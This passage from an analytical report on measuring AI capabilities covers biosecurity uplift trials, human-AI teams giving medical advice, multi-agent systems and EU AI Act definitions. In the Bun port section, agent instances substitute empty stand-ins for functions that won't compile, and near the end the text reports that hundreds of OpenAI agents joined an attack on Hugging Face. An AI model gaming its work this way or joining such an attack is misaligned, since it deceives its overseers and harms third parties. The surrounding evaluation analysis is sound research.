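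The models in the trial are now old. The trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in its final weeks. The comparison group, which had internet access without AI, is also becoming less realistic. Active Site had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display, and someone in 2026 who can't get the newest model can usually get an older one. A trial of a new release may need two comparison groups, one with an AI-free internet and one with last year's models.

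### Developers' thresholds and the users they name

AI developers set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was treating Claude Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern synthesizing existing chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model hadn't reached "CB-2", which concerns novel weapons. In this summary, the capabilities belong to the model, and the two levels differ by task.

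Anthropic then added that the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This specifies the users and the condition of the system but not the comparator, so the uplift could mean a gain over the internet alone or over an earlier Claude model. The statement also doesn't cover Fable 5, which runs with additional safeguards.

Hong and colleagues' result doesn't contradict it, because their participants were novices using models from a year earlier. Anthropic made the same distinction between users for its smaller model Sonnet 5. The company considered the uplift limited for threat actors who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up those with expertise.

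The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more explicit about the baseline. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Novices are defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Because the baseline is fixed, the measured uplift can't shrink just because older models get better. Active Site's internet group, which had no AI tools, was fairly close to that baseline.

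A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which is again uplift, but for a different user. Or it can be connected to tools and equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention. The second capability involves no user, so it belongs to the system of model, tools and equipment.

OpenAI says it won't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, while a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. A trial with novices is relevant to the High level but provides little evidence about either route to Critical. A test of the system alone is appropriate for the route without a user. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test from OpenAI's system card, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow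 the model can carry out on its own.

OpenAI's first Critical designation, given to GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity in September 2026, was also for something the system can do without a user's help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The definitions may change, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

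## Medical advice: when a person with a model does worse than the model alone

Active Site's trial couldn't test the models on their own, because a language model can't do physical lab work. The comparison is easier for medical advice, since a person can judge a set of symptoms, a model can judge a written description of them, and the two can work together. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared all three. People with a model did much worse than the model alone, and on one measure they did worse than people without it.

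### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that the symptoms might indicate.

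The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults online in late 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group could chat with GPT-4o, another with Llama 3 and a third with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person judged up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. The conditions part of an answer counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

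Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. The control group's figure for conditions comes from The Decoder's article on the 2025 preprint, *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
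| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a model | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| Control group | 47% | no significant difference from people with a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Across all four groups, 43% of answers gave the best course of action, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

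The rule for scoring conditions favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so some of the 60-point gap between models and their users may reflect short answers. The question about what to do allowed only one answer, and the gap on that question was about 12 points. For Llama 3, that smaller gap could be due to chance.

### Where the right answer got lost

Performance dropped at two stages. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, this was about 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone. The share of people who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower.

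Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones.

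A doctor would have asked the patient for more information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. In 66 cases, the diagnosis that the doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. When Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, the scenario written by doctors already included much of the information that a doctor would normally have to gather from the patient, though it also contained irrelevant details.

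The models also made mistakes. Two replies focused on a single term in the user's message that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

It isn't always clear whether the person or the model made the mistake. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model correctly sent one to emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but they also note that only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. The other left out this important detail, and the model gave its advice without a follow-up question about it.

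The second loss happened when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two users seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, one of them because "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some users corrected the model's errors. For example, when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic, which is pain from a kidney stone, the user steered the conversation back and reached the right answer.

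The Decoder points out that the researchers connected to the models directly, without the system instructions of a consumer product, and didn't test reasoning models. A product that interviews its users might well lose less at the first step. But newer products still make serious errors. In a test of ChatGPT Health described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the product recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the emergencies, instead of sending the patients to an emergency department.

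### Augmentation and synergy

Let h be the success rate of people alone, a that of the system alone, and t that of people and system together. A team shows *augmentation*, or positive uplift, if t > h. It shows *synergy* if t > max(h, a), meaning that the team does better than either the people or the system alone.

In the Oxford trial, the control group (h) scored 47% at naming conditions, the models alone (a) averaged 94.9%, and people using a model (t) scored at most 34.5%. The teams were at least 12 points below the control group, so there was no augmentation, and at least 60 points below the models, so there was no synergy. At choosing a course of action, the teams did about as well as the control group and about 12 points worse than the models.

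Bean and colleagues also tested the same models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, choosing questions that matched the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly scored at least 60%, roughly the passing mark. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

A hospital that could let a program read scans by itself has reason to demand synergy before it pays doctors to check every result. Someone at home with a headache can't leave the task to the model alone, because no doctor has written up her symptoms for it. She needs to know whether she'll do better with the model than with a search engine, which is a question about augmentation.

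Synergy gets harder to achieve as the system improves. Suppose a person sees the system's answer to each case and either keeps it or changes it. If she corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share o of its correct answers, then

t = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c.

The team beats the system alone only if (1 − a)c > a·o, where a is the system's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and o is the share of its correct answers that the person changes to wrong ones. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a person corrects 4 of its 10 errors but changes 5 of its 90 correct answers to wrong ones. The total falls to 89, even though the person corrects 40% of the errors and spoils only about 6% of the correct answers. If the system got only 60 cases right, the same rates would raise the total to about 73.

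*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives formal conditions for synergy from a similar trade-off and applies them to seven medical studies. The teams achieved synergy in three of the studies, one on X-rays and two on endoscopy. In the other four, the AI did better than unaided people, and people didn't correct enough of its errors.

### How often teams beat their better member

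The Oxford result was unusually bad, but people working with AI often fail to beat the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 74 studies on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66). Where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI on average.

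Medical training doesn't guarantee a gain from using a model either. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which found that access to a language model didn't improve physicians' clinical reasoning. Bean and colleagues also describe two studies in which the AI alone did better than doctors using it. In one, physicians with a model diagnosed cases only marginally better than physicians without one. In the other, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it.

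A more encouraging recent paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), re-examined the 74 studies and found that people rarely had a chance to learn. A typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice. Only ten studies told people whether their answers were right.

Average synergy was 0.12 standard deviations with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was larger, with synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so it may help mainly people who can find out when the AI was wrong. But no study had varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, and the 0.30 comes from only 24 of the 370 results.

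*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% and 0%. This is strong evidence of augmentation, but whether it was also synergy depends on how often the same model would have been right alone.

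Perhaps the students gained and the British public didn't because the students knew which findings mattered and could recognise a plausible diagnosis. The illnesses also differed. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions, for which search engines are already helpful, and they warn that results might differ for rare ones.

### A separate skill at working with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but in this report's terms the gains are augmentation, because they are measured against people working alone.

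*Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives figures that would also amount to synergy. It reports that Llama alone got 39% of the problems right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, while people working with Llama got 78%. Subtracting the 23-point gain from working with Llama implies that people alone got roughly 55%.

GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Oxford trial, where its users gained nothing, so the weights alone can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that people can check a step in a reasoning problem more easily than a diagnosis.

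Riedl and Weidmann used a statistical model that estimates two abilities for each person, θ for solving problems alone and κ for solving them with AI. In a simplified version, a person solves a problem of difficulty b alone with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

and κ replaces θ when she has AI. Take two people with θ = 0 and a problem with b = 0. Each has a 50% chance of solving it alone. If their values of κ are 0.5 and 2, their chances with AI are 62% and 88%, a difference that no test of them alone would have revealed.

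Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what others know and think did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Such a person might realise that she needs to tell the model that the headache was sudden. People with high ability still did best overall, while those with lower ability gained most from AI.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (2026), a pilot study of forecasting, reports a similar result. Most participants either adopted the model's forecast or used the model to confirm a guess they had already made, and the second group forecast worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with the model and matched or beat a prediction market. Curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another's perspective distinguished this minority better than raw cognitive ability did. The results are preliminary,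 and a replication is in preparation.

### One bearer or two in contact

If a person and a system do badly together, the failure could belong to the team, or it could result from poor communication between two separate bearers. Beverley and colleagues describe two infantrymen whose abilities as a group are easy to predict from what each man can do. The Oxford teams' 34.5% would have been much harder to predict from the 47% scored by people without the model and the 94.9% scored by the model alone. But an unexpected joint result isn't enough to make the team a new bearer. Two people who share no language may also do badly together, and an interpreter could solve the problem without changing what either of them knows.

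A more useful test is whether results from some pairings predict results from others. As with models and scaffolds, we can write the average score of person p with system m as a sum:

t(p, m) = μ + π_p + α_m + (πα)_pm,

where μ is again the overall average, π_p and α_m show how well this person and this system tend to do with any partner, and the last term is the interaction between them. If the last term is small, we can predict a new pairing from how each member did with other partners. The ability to work with AI then belongs to the person, as κ suggests, and the ability to work with people belongs to the system. If the last term is large and lasts over time, there is a good reason to credit the pair itself.

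The Oxford trial can't separate these terms, because each participant used only one model and judged at most two scenarios. Its participants also had no history with the chat window, unlike Otto with his notebook. The trial does support a claim about a type of pairing, namely that UK adults like these, using this model in a plain chat window, usually fail to name a relevant condition in scenarios like these. We can make that claim without attributing a capability to anything besides the people and the system.

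The translator who has used one tax assistant for five years is a better candidate for having a capability that belongs to the partnership. She may have learned that the assistant misreads handwritten invoices and that she has to mention her second job. Suppose she and someone new to this assistant both switched to a different one. If she then did no better than the newcomer, her earlier advantage belonged to the partnership. If she still did better, the advantage was probably her own skill.

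There is little evidence about people who have practised working with a particular model. Of the ten studies with feedback that Berger and colleagues found, only three looked at how people's use of AI changed from one task to the next. They also examined three studies for which they had data on each task, and found that people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only when they had useful signals to learn from. A provider can also replace the model behind a chat window overnight, so even a practised user may be working with a different model without noticing.

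### Testing people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose that researchers make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Unlike tests without people, these can directly measure whether a system is helpful or easy to understand. They also hope such tests will encourage developers to build systems that help people instead of replacing them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026).

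One objection to joint tests is that they cost too much. Active Site's trial was expensive, but most joint tests don't need a laboratory. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for the whole sample, not counting the doctors' time and the recruitment platform's fees. Delay is a harder problem. Their article came out in February 2026, 16 months after they finished collecting data, and developers had released many newer models by then.

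Simulated users would be faster to test than real people, but they did not reproduce real people's results when Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores for each scenario had no relationship to the real participants' scores on this measure. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best course of action or none did. These results are a reason for caution about *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, which also used simulated human collaborators. It found, across 1,482 sessions, that adding relevant collaborators can lower a team's performance if nothing coordinates their work.

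The other objection is that the score depends on whom the evaluator recruits. If one developer tests its medical assistant on students and another tests an identical assistant on the general public, the first will probably report better results. An evaluator can reduce this problem by randomly assigning people from one population to the different systems, as Bean and colleagues did. If the evaluator kept the same panel for every new release, its members would get better at using AI, and the scores would rise even if the models didn't improve. Recruiting new people from the same population each time avoids this, but the results still apply only to people like them.

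Tests of people and models working together are still uncommon. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on people's own reports of their views and use of chatbots. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Centaur Benchmarks* project, which Haupt and Brynjolfsson work on, says it is still preparing its own evaluations.

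Existing benchmarks can be adapted in the meantime. *ChatBench* took 396 questions from MMLU, the exam set that researchers used to test expert personas. It collected answers from two models alone, from people alone, and from people in 7,336 conversations with the models. The accuracy of the models on their own did not predict how accurate people were when using them. Because *ChatBench* publishes all three sets of results, a reader can check for augmentation and synergy on the same questions.

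## Groups of agents: abilities that no single instance shows

A person can tell a model things it doesn't know, such as where they feel pain. It is less obvious what a second instance of the same model adds, since both run on the same weights. Developers still give groups of instances jobs far too large for one conversation. One group wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that can build the core of the Linux operating system.

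### Four ways for many instances to beat one

A group can make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 50 instances each have a 5% chance of finding the answer, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A group can therefore be very likely to find an answer that any single instance would probably miss.

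The group still has to recognise the right answer among the 50. If it picks one at random, its success rate falls back to 5%. A test that accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones would accept, on average, 2.5 right answers and 0.95 wrong ones, so more than a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong.

The formula also fails if copies of one model tend to get stuck on the same tasks. Suppose the 5% is an average over ten equally common kinds of task, and the model gets one kind right half the time and the other nine never. Fifty attempts will almost always solve a task of the first kind, so the group succeeds on 10% of all tasks, not 92%.

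A group also does more computation in total, since ten instances can write about ten times as much reasoning as one. But a single instance could reason for longer too, so this advantage doesn't require a group.

Dividing the work also helps because an instance can take in only a limited amount of text, and irrelevant text can distract it. If four instances of the tax assistant each read the invoices for a different quarter of the year, each has less to read and together they finish sooner than one would.

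Finally, instances can check one another's work, though discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model of this. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer. In each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. One round then changes p by

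(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only if p < a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66%, while a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Real discussions are less regular, because an agent's chance of switching probably depends on how many others disagree with it.

### The matched-budget test

To find out what the organisation of a group contributes, an evaluator should compare it with one instance that has the same tokens, time and tools. Let g be the group's success rate, s the success rate of one ordinary run, and f the best success rate that the group's budget could buy without any communication. Then

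g − s = (g − f) + (f − s).

The last bracket measures the effect of the larger budget, and only g − f is due to organisation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lets the comparison system spend its budget on longer reasoning or on separate attempts followed by a fixed vote, as long as no attempt uses another's output. Nobody can test every such system, so f may be higher than the best score measured, and organisation may add less than it seems to.

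In an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, a single run answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and a group of five debating agents answered 71.5% correctly. A majority vote on the answers those five agents gave before the debate was correct 74.7% of the time. The extra attempts raised accuracy, and the debate then lost some of that gain.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies. A group of agents beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but lost its lead in 53 of them when the comparison system also got several attempts. On average, groups were 4.2 percentage points behind baselines with several attempts or matched resources. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may understate how well groups perform in general.

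A useful comparison between a group and a single agent doesn't always require exactly equal resources. If the group uses more resources and does no better, its organisation didn't help. But if it uses more and does better, the result doesn't show whether the improvement came from the organisation or the extra resources.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect little from messages between agents. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the messages that a group produces from C, and Y the right answer. Messages can lose information about Y but can't add any, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal single agent could write the same messages itself and derive an answer from them in the same way, so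 it could do at least as well as the group.

Tran and Kiela's argument assumes an ideal reader, but real models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long input. A group that divides or filters the text may then do better. The argument also doesn't cover groups whose members fetch new information.

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and groups equal numbers of reasoning tokens for questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate, the best of five group designs, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say that neither could produce useful reasoning at that length. At every budget above 100 tokens, a single agent was best or statistically tied with the best. They didn't match the amount of text that agents read, and this difference would normally favour the groups.

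### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Multi-step work with tools gives groups more opportunities. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four group designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. These are the average success rates for one agent and for a group with a coordinator that assigns work and combines the results:

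| Task | One agent | Group with coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The relative gain in finance is 80.8%. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps. The group instead assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

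The worst result, a 70% relative loss in Minecraft, came from agents that worked separately. Software joined their outputs without voting on them or comparing them, so the group had extra attempts but no way to recognise a good one. Across all tasks and group designs, the average change was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same maximum total number of steps. They also say they matched reasoning tokens, but their efficiency figures imply that groups with a coordinator used about three times as many tokens as single agents for nearly the same overall success rate. Some of the gain in finance may therefore be due to extra computation. Extra computation is less likely to explain the groups' worse performance in Minecraft, because it should have helped them.

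They also found that using a group tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This fits the simple model of discussion, in which agents that are usually right have more correct answers to lose. A strong agent may also just leave little room for improvement.

Larger groups use more resources to coordinate. Kim and colleagues tried groups of up to nine agents, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose beyond that.

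Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent splits a question into parts and starts other agents to search for each part in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, a group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

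This test didn't give the group and the single agent equal token budgets. Anthropic says its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that groups work mainly because they help use enough tokens.

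The organisation may still help. If a single instance's context window fills up before it can use four times the tokens, f stays low even with the larger budget, and dividing the work makes the extra tokens useful. Running a single agent with the group's full token budget would test this.

### A compiler and a port

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, though it relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on some computers. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, creator of the Swift programming language, was generally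 impressed by the code.

No instance managed the others. Each claimed a task by writing a small file, which stopped the rest from taking it, and later merged its changes into the shared code. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But building the Linux kernel was one big task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running sixteen instances was no more useful than running one.

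Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in a file that the new compiler had handled. This let different instances look for different bugs. The group needed Carlini's tests as well as his way of making the task divisible. He says the program checking the work has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

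Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a larger project with more checking. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. He wanted to move Bun's 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. In May 2026, he used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that start instances and pass work between them. At most four workflows ran at once, with 16 instances each.

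In most workflows, one instance wrote the code, two others reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer found code that freed memory while another part of the program still needed it, a mistake that Rust's compiler had accepted.

After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The new version had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, and the developers have since fixed them all.

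Sumner, who calls this the work of one engineer, spent about three hours planning how to translate common patterns, then monitored the output for most of the 11 days. He had the workflow's instructions changed when instances disrupted one another's work with commands that affected shared files, and again when they substituted empty stand-ins for functions that wouldn't compile. The port therefore shows what an experienced engineer can do with up to 64 instances at a time, not what the instances can do unsupervised.

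Neither project compared the group with a single instance, and such a comparison would be hard to design. One instance working through the compiler's sessions in sequence could use the same number of tokens but might take 16 times as long, or more than seven months. Each of Carlini's sessions already started with no memory of earlier ones and relied on the code and notes in the shared folder, so running one instance at a time might have produced most of the same compiler, in which case the group mainly made the work faster.

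### Ship navigation and group judgements

Philosophers and social scientists have asked whether a human group can have abilities of its own. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a navigation team on a US Navy ship found the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship measured the bearings of landmarks and reported them by telephone. One crew member wrote the bearings in a log, and another drew them as lines on a chart to see where they crossed. Hutchins argued that the whole team, with its instruments and charts, calculated the position, and that such a team can have cognitive properties that no member has.

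When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the crew had to correct each bearing by hand. After some trial and error, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic, though nobody had planned it.

Someone can accept this whole description and still deny that the team has an ability beyond those of its members. On this reductive view, one sailor can measure bearings, another can plot them, a telephone connects them, and there is nothing more to explain. Beverley and colleagues' two infantrymen fit this view well.

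Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that we can't always work out a group's judgement on a question from its members' judgements on that same question. Suppose the translator's laptop is deductible only if she bought it this year *and* uses it mainly for work. Three instances of the tax assistant read her papers and give these answers:

| | Bought this year? | Mainly for work? | Deductible? |
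|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance B | Yes | No | No |
| Instance C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict the tax rule. The laptop counts as deductible if the scaffold takes a vote on the two conditions and applies the rule, but not if it takes a vote on the conclusion. List and Pettit held that a group's judgements depend on its members' judgements as a whole and on the procedure for combining them. They thought a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right, without containing anything mysterious beyond its members and their organisation.

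For an evaluator, it matters more whether tests of the members predict what the group will do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme example in which three agents each know one of three random bits and must say whether the number of ones is odd. One agent does no better than chance, and neither do two that share their bits, but three that share their bits are always right. The reductive view fully explains this result, but tests of single agents or pairs would have given no sign of it.

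Knowing the members and their arrangement isn't always enough to predict how a group will perform either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five instances of a small Llama model a choice among four candidates. All five saw evidence that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw part of the evidence that favoured the right one. A single instance with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five instances could discuss what they knew, but they chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing.

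One reason is that the instances rarely shared everything. They all mentioned their own extra evidence in full on only 6% of questions. Instances that had divided evidence and voted independently did even worse, scoring 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. But when the researcher replaced the messages with irrelevant ones from other questions, the group scored 24.8%, so there is little sign that the content of the discussion helped. A reductive account of this group would have to include what its members tend to leave out in discussion, which a test of one instance with all the evidence doesn't measure.

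### Members that share their weights

Hutchins's sailors had different training and experience, whereas copies of one model differ only in their prompts, histories, tools and chance variations in sampling. Any copy can take over another's job if it gets the same notes, so a single instance could in principle fill every role in turn. The group's only specialists are those the scaffold creates by giving instances different instructions or evidence.

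Shared weights also make shared mistakes more likely. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five debating copies of Llama agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately. Overall, the debate was about as accurate as a vote over 16 separate answers, which used fewer tokens. Agreement among copies is weaker evidence that an answer is right when they have discussed it first.

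Giving the copies different information can help. Sumner's reviewers had the same weights as the instance that wrote the code, but they hadn't read its reasoning and had the opposite task. Still, 19 faults got through, most of them from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Reviewers that share the writer's assumptions could easily miss such a fault, though human reviewers might too.

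Mixing models is another possible remedy, but early results are modest, and a weaker model that makes different mistakes also makes more of them. Adding a Qwen model to the Llama group made their mistakes less alike but raised the accuracy of their vote by only 0.3 points. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, mixed groups with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower than groups of only the strong model. Without a coordinator, mixed groups scored 2 points higher.

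The weights still matter to what a group can do. Carlini reports that Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that could compile any large real project, whereas Opus 4.6 could produce one that did. So it is reasonable to say that Opus 4.6 can write such a compiler with 16 instances, these tests, this way of sharing tasks and $20,000. That claim is about a model in a named scaffold, which includes the number of instances. Without those conditions, readers could take it to mean that one instance can write the compiler in an ordinary conversation.

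A developer's safety tests don't show what a group of agents can do together if they cover only one instance at a time. For example, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

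## The EU AI Act: duties attached to models and duties attached to systems

A group of agents may share one set of weights but involve several companies: one that trained the model, one that wrote the scaffold and one that started the job. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides legal duties among such companies. Duties for a model depend on its capability, which in practice mostly means how much computation went into training it, while duties for a system depend mainly on what people use it for.

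### What counts as a model and what counts as a system

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, an *AI system* is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. A *general-purpose AI system* is a system based on such a model that can itself serve a variety of purposes.

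Article 3 has no separate definition of "AI model". The boundary between a model and a system comes from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open the Act. Under that recital, a model is only a component, and it becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Adding a plain chat window therefore turns a model into a system, as does adding a scaffold with a search engine and dozens of model instances. The European Commission says that AI agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them.

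The Commission can count different sets of weights as one model. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with its large first training run and remains the same model whatever the same provider does to it afterwards. Harding and Sharadin would count each fine-tuned version as a new model. But if a different company does the fine-tuning, the Commission may treat the result as a new model with a new provider. Two files with identical weights can therefore have a different legal status because of who trained them.

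### How a model comes to pose a "systemic risk"

The Act's heaviest model duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Such a risk is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and could spread widely through the products built on the model. It could also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to things such as public health or security. The Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the example of making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

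*High-impact capabilities* are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission expects this level to rise over time. The property is extrinsic, like the vulnerability of McKitrick's defended city, so a model could lose its high-impact capabilities without any change to its weights if competitors released better models.

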